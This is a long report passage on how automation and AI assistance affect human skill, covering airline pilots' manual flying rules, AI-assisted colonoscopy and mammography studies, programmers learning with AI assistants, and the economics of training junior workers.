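The FAA's alert *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged, but did not require, airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a similar non-binding bulletin that April.

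Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA therefore couldn't tell whether its alert had worked. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed their own data on autopilot use. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these limited it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

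Training didn't clearly give pilots enough practice in manual flying. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on it. A pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes while being graded. Pilots' own assessments are a poor substitute for measuring their skill. The auditors cited a Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On basic instruments, the group's average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA standard of 4.

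The FAA pointed to its 2013 training rule, which airlines had until 2019 to meet in full. The rule added training in hand-flown departures and arrivals, stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings. These exercises address several of the weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found.

American law also requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly (section 121.439 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Those made in an approved simulator can count. Like the minimum shifts for reactor operators, this requirement is easy to check but shows little about the quality of the practice. The long-haul first officers in *Flying the Needles* averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90 days. That is more than twice the American minimum, yet they still flew less accurately.

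The FAA has been reluctant to set a higher number. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urged airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights where practicable. It also told them to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence", and said the captain should decide each time, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. This means a tired crew doesn't have to fly by hand to meet a target, but a pilot who always finds a reason to leave the autopilot on may get very little practice.

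According to RASG-PA's 2024 advice, pilots may also be reluctant to fly manually because airlines record flight data and might punish them for less precise flying. RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate more variation while pilots rebuild their skills, and that they encourage manual practice, especially among crews of large long-haul aircraft.

European advice remains more cautious. In June 2025, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* updated the earlier bulletin and noted that some European airlines still required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA contrasted its position with a 2022 FAA circular that raised the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations. In recommendations that are still voluntary, EASA asked airlines to assess carefully when such practice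 was safe and to monitor flight data for harmful deviations.

### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relying on automation further by letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots on large airliners, and the proposal could reduce the number that airlines need on long flights. In a study for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined whether the arrangement could be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty. (eMCOs are these extended minimum-crew operations. SiPOs are flights with a single pilot throughout, which another part of the project covered.)

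The researchers first described how two pilots divide their tasks. They then considered what would change in scenarios such as an engine failure, a fuel leak and a loss of cabin pressure if one pilot were resting. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and system failures.

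Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated. One reason is that a pilot may fall ill. In one simulation study, a colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can also pick up subtle signs, such as odd inputs or sweating, and is more reliable than the available sensors. The resting pilot can't take over at once, because sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

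The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the experiments assumed that one pilot would be away for 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

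The study did not measure a higher accident rate. Manufacturers hadn't supplied details of some of the systems they planned to use, and one of the experiments had few participants. But under EASA's test, missing evidence counts against the change, because whoever wants to remove the second pilot has to show that flights would remain as safe. EASA has since decided to concentrate on developing better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and says that new ways of operating would depend on first showing that this technology improves safety.

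Read strictly, the complementarity-only rule would permanently reserve the second pilot's work for people, because it is within human ability. EASA's test would let machines take over that work once they were shown to do it as safely. The study also shows that a crew's oversight capacity depends on having a second person who is awake and informed, as well as on each pilot's skill.

### An autopilot ban or a practice floor

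Under the performance reading of the policy, regulators would ban autopilots wherever people could fly well enough without them. Crews could still use the autopilot at high altitude and in other procedures that need its precision, but they would have to fly by hand for much of the climb, descent and approach. This would give them far more practice than they get now and might keep their minds on the flight. When Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, 20 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight when the autopilot was on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand using raw instrument data.

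The ban would do less for long-haul pilots, who seem to need practice most. A long-haul pilot who makes three landings a month would spend longer at the controls on each flight but would still make only three landings. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggested extra training, schedules that mix long and short flights, and more frequent moves between the two fleets. All of these would address the shortage of landings without removing the autopilot.

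A ban would also remove some of the safety that automation provides. In its 2013 alert, the FAA credited autoflight systems with improving safety and precision, even as it warned about lost skill. EASA adds that these systems reduce opportunities for error and free the crew to monitor the flight. RASG-PA points to Airbus figures showing lower fatal accident rates in newer generations of aircraft. Those aircraft differ in more than their autopilots, so the figures don't show how many accidents a ban would cause. Losing the autopilot could be serious in an emergency. Rutten and colleagues found that a lone pilot dealing with a complex failure needed a working autopilot to complete all the recovery actions.

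As with the tumour scans, whether extra manual flying reduces accidents overall depends on how often people have to take over. If pilots had to take over on one flight in 1,000, their added skill would have to prevent more than 1,000 times as many accidents per takeover as the extra manual flying caused per ordinary flight. The true frequency of takeovers and the size of the benefit are unknown.

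Requiring a minimum amount of manual flying keeps most of automation's benefits. A pilot could fly one approach in several by hand, in good conditions, and do the riskier exercises in a simulator. Lost skill may also return quickly. RASG-PA cites research by Puentes that found pilots regained up to 75 per cent of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice, but a crew whose automation fails close to the ground may have less time than that.

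On present evidence, a minimum practice requirement is the better policy for airline flying, but the existing one looks too weak. Three landings in 90 days is a low minimum, and it doesn't test the skills that gave the pilots in Casner's study the most trouble. A better rule would require a minimum number of recent approaches flown on raw data, which airlines could track using the flight data they already record. No study yet shows whether pilots need two a month or ten. Pilots would also need regular simulator sessions in which they navigate without the computer and diagnose unannounced failures.

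## Colonoscopy before, during and after AI assistance

Airline pilots lose practice because the autopilot does the flying, but in AI-assisted colonoscopy the doctor still performs the whole procedure and the AI only marks possible polyps on the screen. If doctors get worse at unaided colonoscopy after using this kind of help, automation can weaken a skill without taking over the task.

### What the software shows and what clinics measure

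In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In computer-aided detection, a neural network analyses the camera image in real time and highlights anything that looks like a polyp. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that displays these highlights as green boxes on the doctor's monitor. The doctor still decides whether a marked spot matters and what to do about it.

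A single colonoscopy misses about 26 per cent of adenomas and 9 per cent of advanced ones, which are the most likely to become cancerous. Some never come into view, while others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it doesn't directly help doctors find a polyp hidden behind a fold.

Clinics judge endoscopists mainly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. But the rate is crude, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as one with five large ones.

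AI raises the adenoma detection rate in most randomised trials. A meta-analysis of 44 such trials, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), found a rate of 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without.

### Unaided detection in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged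 28 years of experience.

Before they began using AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69). The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of odds ratios that fit the data, was 0.53 to 0.89.

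On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent (186 of 734). That was also below the old unaided rate, although the difference could be due to chance. These figures show no improvement from the software over how the clinics had worked before.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the AI's boxes become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If they are right, the doctors' habits changed more than their ability. The researchers argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like.

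The patients may have changed instead. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, and it did fall in both cases. Adjusting for age and sex would account for only part of such a change, and the clinics had no recorded reason for more than a third of the unaided examinations. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Zhou points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which can strongly affect how much a doctor finds.

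The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average on their own, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall.

In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the size of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their December 2025 reply to letters about the study, calling the work hypothesis-generating and saying that trials should determine whether the effect was genuine.

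### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, and then had it taken away altogether before their unaided performance was measured again. Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, also worked on this one. The endoscopists aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 before the trial. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000, so they were inexperienced but not beginners.

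The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Its outcome was the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Doctors judged a polyp's size by eye, comparing it with an instrument of known size. Norway's national registry uses this detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
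| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI on, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). Their average afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but it was raised by three doctors with low rates doing only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. After adjustment for who did the procedures, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which gives no clear evidence of a lasting gain. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in either phase.

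Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the AI is hard to separate from ordinary learning. The inexperienced doctors performed their last-phase procedures an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones. They might have improved in that time without AI, in which case using it could have harmed their skills even if their results stayed the same. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout to show how much they would have improved.

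### Whether the two results conflict

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so the Norwegian data fit poorly with a loss that large. But the Polish estimate is also uncertain, and odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89 fit both studies.

A fairer test compares the two estimates directly. Their log odds ratios differ by 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.17. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time. This suggests a real difference but does not meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. The calculation may overstate the precision of both studies, since doctors can react to AI very differently. Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three improved and three got worse.

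The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a decline among the experienced doctors. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect fades once the AI is removed. A doctor who expects to have the AI back tomorrow may still partly rely on its boxes appearing today, while one who knows it has gone may return to searching properly. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have depended little on the AI, since they found no more with it than without it, and some endoscopists in the trial disliked its sound signal.

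Different outcome measures could explain some of the gap. A drop in detection limited to adenomas under 5 millimetres would lower the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one, which excludes polyps that small. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per unaided procedure after the AI arrived (0.063) as before (0.062), which is consistent with this explanation. However, advanced adenomas are rare enough that a modest fall could have gone undetected.

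### Longer and larger studies

If the fading explanation is right, unaided detection should decline wherever AI is still used nearby. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that used AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 procedures, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25 per cent improved, and the others showed no significant change.

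This is evidence against a steady loss of skill, but Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over three years could mask one. An otherwise favourable editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the study team included developers of the AI system and that the doctors were not beginners.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate with AI. The letter attributes this to the boxes drawing attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. It's also possible that higher-risk patients ended up in the rooms without AI, because matching balances only the characteristics that researchers record.

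The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared whole American veterans' hospitals, some of which received the devices by random selection. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 control hospitals.

That comparison bears on a suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already deskilled the doctors in their control groups. In the veterans' study, the controls were hospitals giving their usual care, and results were still better with AI. In Poland, the rate for all procedures after the AI arrived, with and without it, was 24.0 per cent, down from 28.4. The American result makes it more likely that a change in the patients explains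 at least part of the Polish decline. It doesn't show what American doctors would find if their devices were switched off, and Dominitz and colleagues describe possible deskilling as undetermined.

The evidence for lasting deskilling among trained endoscopists is weak. A temporary drop in attention on days without AI is plausible, but nobody has yet run the randomised crossover trial that could confirm it.

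### The possible loss against the extra detection

Even if the loss seen in the Polish study is real, the benefit of AI could still outweigh it. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the meta-analysis of 44 trials, and lowers it by 6 when it is off. A clinic that uses AI for a share *s* of its procedures gains 8*s* − 6(1 − *s*) points overall, which is positive once *s* passes 43 per cent. If the control doctors in those trials had already lost 6 points, the true gain over their original rate is only 2 points, and *s* has to pass 75 per cent. A clinic that uses AI for nearly every patient benefits in both cases, but one that uses it only occasionally could end up with a lower detection rate than if it had never adopted AI.

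Finding more adenomas does not necessarily prevent more cancers, however. Much of the gain consists of very small adenomas, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, and doctors using AI also remove roughly 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that would never have become cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI assistance reduces cancers or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against the software because such evidence was lacking.

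GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an analysis of American health records. Cancers that appeared between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as under earlier practice. The analysis compares different periods, so other improvements in care may account for some of the difference. The same caution about small adenomas applies to the six-point fall in Poland, which may have harmed patients less than its size implies.

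Breast screening offers better evidence of benefit. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's three published analyses. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, without increasing false alarms among healthy women.

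Some of the extra cancers detected could be harmless, so the later follow-up matters. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers surfaced per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

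Radiologists who read less also get less practice, unless they use the time saved to read other scans. In this respect, MASAI is closer to autopilot than AI-assisted colonoscopy is, because an endoscopist with AI still inspects every patient's bowel. MASAI's main outcomes were cancers, recalls and workload, which don't show how well its radiologists would now read without AI. There is also some reason for concern about how well they check the AI, because in smaller experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer.

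The value of an unaided skill depends on whether anyone will need it. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's (2026) *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, and the change he describes depended on keyhole methods becoming good enough for surgeons to treat the complications with them. AI polyp detection is not yet good enough to make unaided skill unnecessary. An endoscopist still has to expose the whole lining of the colon to the camera and catch what the software misses.

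### Applying the rule to detection aids

Under the strict reading, the complementarity-only rule bars both tools. The colonoscopy software works from the same images as the doctor, and a person with enough time could examine a recording frame by frame. Radiologists can also read mammograms without AI.

Under the performance reading, whether the rule allows the AI depends on which human team it is compared with. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a nurse, trainee or technician watching the screen alongside the doctor significantly raised adenoma detection. If a second observer can match the software, the task is within human ability and the rule bars the AI, however hard the extra staff are to find. The case for allowing AI-supported mammography is stronger, because it found more cancers than a team of two radiologists in the Swedish trial. A third radiologist might close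 the gap, but the trial didn't include one.

The comparative reading is hard to apply here because the software can't perform a colonoscopy alone, and these trials tested doctors working with it. If regulators compared aided with unaided doctors, the Norwegian results would support allowing AI for the inexperienced group but not for the veterans. Similarly, in a randomised trial at centres with high detection rates, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI helped junior endoscopists but did not significantly raise the overall detection rate.

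Under the comparative reading, the software would therefore go first to doctors who are still learning, for whom never-skilling is the main concern. The little evidence from colonoscopy is reassuring. Orzeszko and colleagues found that doctors trained with AI later detected adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients when working without it, compared with 30.3 per cent for doctors trained conventionally. But each group had only three doctors, so the difference may be due more to the individual doctors than to their training.

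The comparative reading has a further problem. Taken at face value, the Polish figures show that a tool can come to qualify because using it has made doctors worse. Before the AI arrived, unaided doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients. They later found them in 25.3 per cent with the AI's help, so the software would not have qualified at first. A few months after it arrived, the doctors' unaided rate was 22.4 per cent, and the software would have qualified.

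### Practice without AI

In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that clinics keep the software but schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and track doctors' detection rates with and without it separately. The scheduled periods would set a minimum amount of practice without AI, similar to the minimum shifts required of reactor operators and the minimum landings required of pilots.

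After the AI arrived, doctors at the Polish clinics still did 47 per cent of procedures without it, far more unaided practice than any likely minimum would require, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, more of the same practice is unlikely to reverse it. Doctors might need feedback on what they miss, or some other way to stay attentive when the AI is off. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

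Separate tracking is worthwhile, but it would reveal a problem slowly. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. The 19 Polish doctors together did fewer than that. A large hospital could collect enough in a reasonable time, but a single endoscopist's rate could fall by six percentage points without the figures showing it for years.

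## Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

Most of the endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies learned to find polyps before any software helped them. Programmers who use an AI assistant from the start may never learn to work without one, but they may still have to check its code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), professional engineers who answered two questionnaires six months apart reported a modest shift in their work towards verification.

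### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and was told to finish as fast as possible. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run.

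All participants then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The AI group averaged about 50 per cent and the other group about 65 per cent, a gap of 4.15 points. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points. The measured gap was largest on the debugging questions, which test a skill people need to check AI-written code. One likely reason is that the programmers without AI got more practice with errors during the tasks. They ran into a median of three, compared with one in the AI group.

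The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
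| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the programmers without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or interested ones may simply have asked better questions.

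Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows how working programmers pick up a new tool, and is weaker evidence about how beginners learn to program. It also used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that write code with little input.

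### Losing the assistant after a few minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and the researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip any problem without penalty.

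The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how each group did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
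| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test with the AI's answers. The second experiment instead used a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

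In that experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These participants solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants had again chosen how to use the AI.

These adults had already learned fractions, so the experiments are better evidence about effort and recent practice than about learning a new skill. Their pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so they had much less reason to keep trying than a programmer whose employer's website is down.

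### What happens after the first session

A test taken minutes after a session can measure how much the session taught, but not whether the learner will catch up later. The programmers who scored poorly on Trio might close the gap with an hour's reading once a job required it, or they might learn a little less from every new tool and fall further behind each year.

Studies with a delayed test have produced conflicting results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computing students three short programming tasks to complete using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the code and the search group 69 per cent. But when asked about the tasks without their code in front of them, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the search group 53 per cent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 per cent.

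Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. They were still 3.9 points ahead a week later, although that difference could be due to chance.

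Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish quickly, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them partly for their performance. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who only had it do the work handed in much better essays than the control group, but they no longer had an advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

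Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI improved learning by a modest 0.19 standard deviations on average. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, and design can matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. Those who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions scored 127 per cent higher on practice problems and did no detectably worse in the exam.

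Fan also cites a trial with 120 participants in which unrestricted chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of data from a maths-learning platform after ChatGPT's release. Study time fell on the problems that AI could most easily solve, and students retained less when tested under supervision. In *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026), by contrast, grades stayed broadly stable as students took up AI. But students could resubmit assignments until their code passed, which would hide many differences in skill.

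*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), the longest study of programmers, follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer rapid fixes. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer skill rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. There was no significant link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The signs are an imperfect measure of AI use, because practising on easier problems would produce similar ones. The timing of the shift towards them also doesn't closely match the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

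Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which comes closer to measuring professional training. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, possibly because some learned from the AI while others let it do their work.

None of these studies follows people from their first job to the point where they supervise others. Fan concludes that existing evidence can't settle whether AI is eroding skill across the population. The experiments make it plausible that habitually delegating work to AI slows learning, but they provide little evidence that all AI use does.

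### How juniors pay for their training

Even if AI is a good tutor, beginners need jobs where they can learn from experienced colleagues. Employers have little reason to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes the usual solution, in which juniors do simple work that earns their employer money while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

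Suppose a junior's simple work is worth $90,000 a year to a firm. The firm pays the junior $60,000 and spends $20,000 of senior staff time on training, so it gains $10,000. If AI can then do the same work for $40,000, the firm would lose $40,000 a year by hiring the junior, because it would spend $80,000 on work that is now worth only $40,000 to it.

The firm would break even if the junior accepted a salary of $20,000, which would mean giving up $120,000 over three years. This could still be a good deal for the junior if the training added $300,000 to their later earnings. But few people can live on that salary or borrow against skills they don't yet have, so nobody pays for the training even though it is worth more than it costs.

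*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain between a master and an apprentice. The apprentice can't pay for training in advance or make a binding promise to pay later, so the master teaches gradually and profits from the apprentice's work in the meantime. AI reduces the value of what a beginner can do, but it may make a fully trained worker more productive. In Kellogg Insight (2026), Rayo calls this "a race" between an effect that shrinks the master's profit and one that increases it.

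In the newer version of Garicano and Rayo's model, the outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. In the 2025 version, which defines the ratio slightly differently, a lower value means that training gets shorter and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships altogether.

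A simplified case shows where *e* comes from. Suppose an apprentice works unpaid but can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they know. To keep the apprentice, the master has to teach just fast enough that staying is worth as much as leaving. If both discount future income at a rate *r*, the apprentice's yearly output must then grow in value at rate *r*. When a trained worker produces *V* a year and training lasts *T* years, the master's total discounted profit is *V* × *T* × *e*^(−*rT*). This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, so the apprentice starts with enough knowledge to produce *V*/*e* a year.

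With *V* at $200,000 and *r* at 10 per cent, training lasts ten years, the apprentice starts out producing about $74,000 a year, and the master's profit is about $736,000. AI that can produce $50,000 a year changes nothing, because the apprentice already starts above that level. If AI can produce $120,000, the apprentice has to start at that level to be useful. Training then lasts only about five years, and the master's profit falls to $613,000. If AI can produce $180,000, training lasts about a year and earns the master $190,000, which may not cover the cost of taking someone on. But if AI that produces $120,000 also doubles a trained worker's output to $400,000, the ratio of the worker's output to the AI's is 3.3, and training is more profitable than it was without AI.

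### Who teaches the next generation

Training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices pick up their mentor's tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to write down, by working alongside them. They compete to work with the best experts by accepting lower wages, but wages can't fall below zero, and at that point novices have only their labour to offer.

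When machines take over more of the simple work, the best experts need fewer novices. Some novices move to weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them. Suppose an expert with a skill level of 10 trains four novices and another with a skill level of 6 trains two. The next generation's average skill is (4 × 10 + 2 × 6)/6, or about 8.7. If automation leaves the better expert with two novices and the weaker one with four, the average falls to about 7.3, even though all six novices still have jobs.

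Output rises at first, but later growth can be slower, and in some cases the loss to future generations outweighs the gain. The effect can also reverse if automation saves the best experts enough time to run more projects, because they may then take on more novices in total. Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how technology moves juniors between mentors.

### Fewer people hired

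If AI is breaking the bargain between juniors and employers, employers should be hiring fewer people, perhaps without many layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports such a pattern from a November 2026 study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

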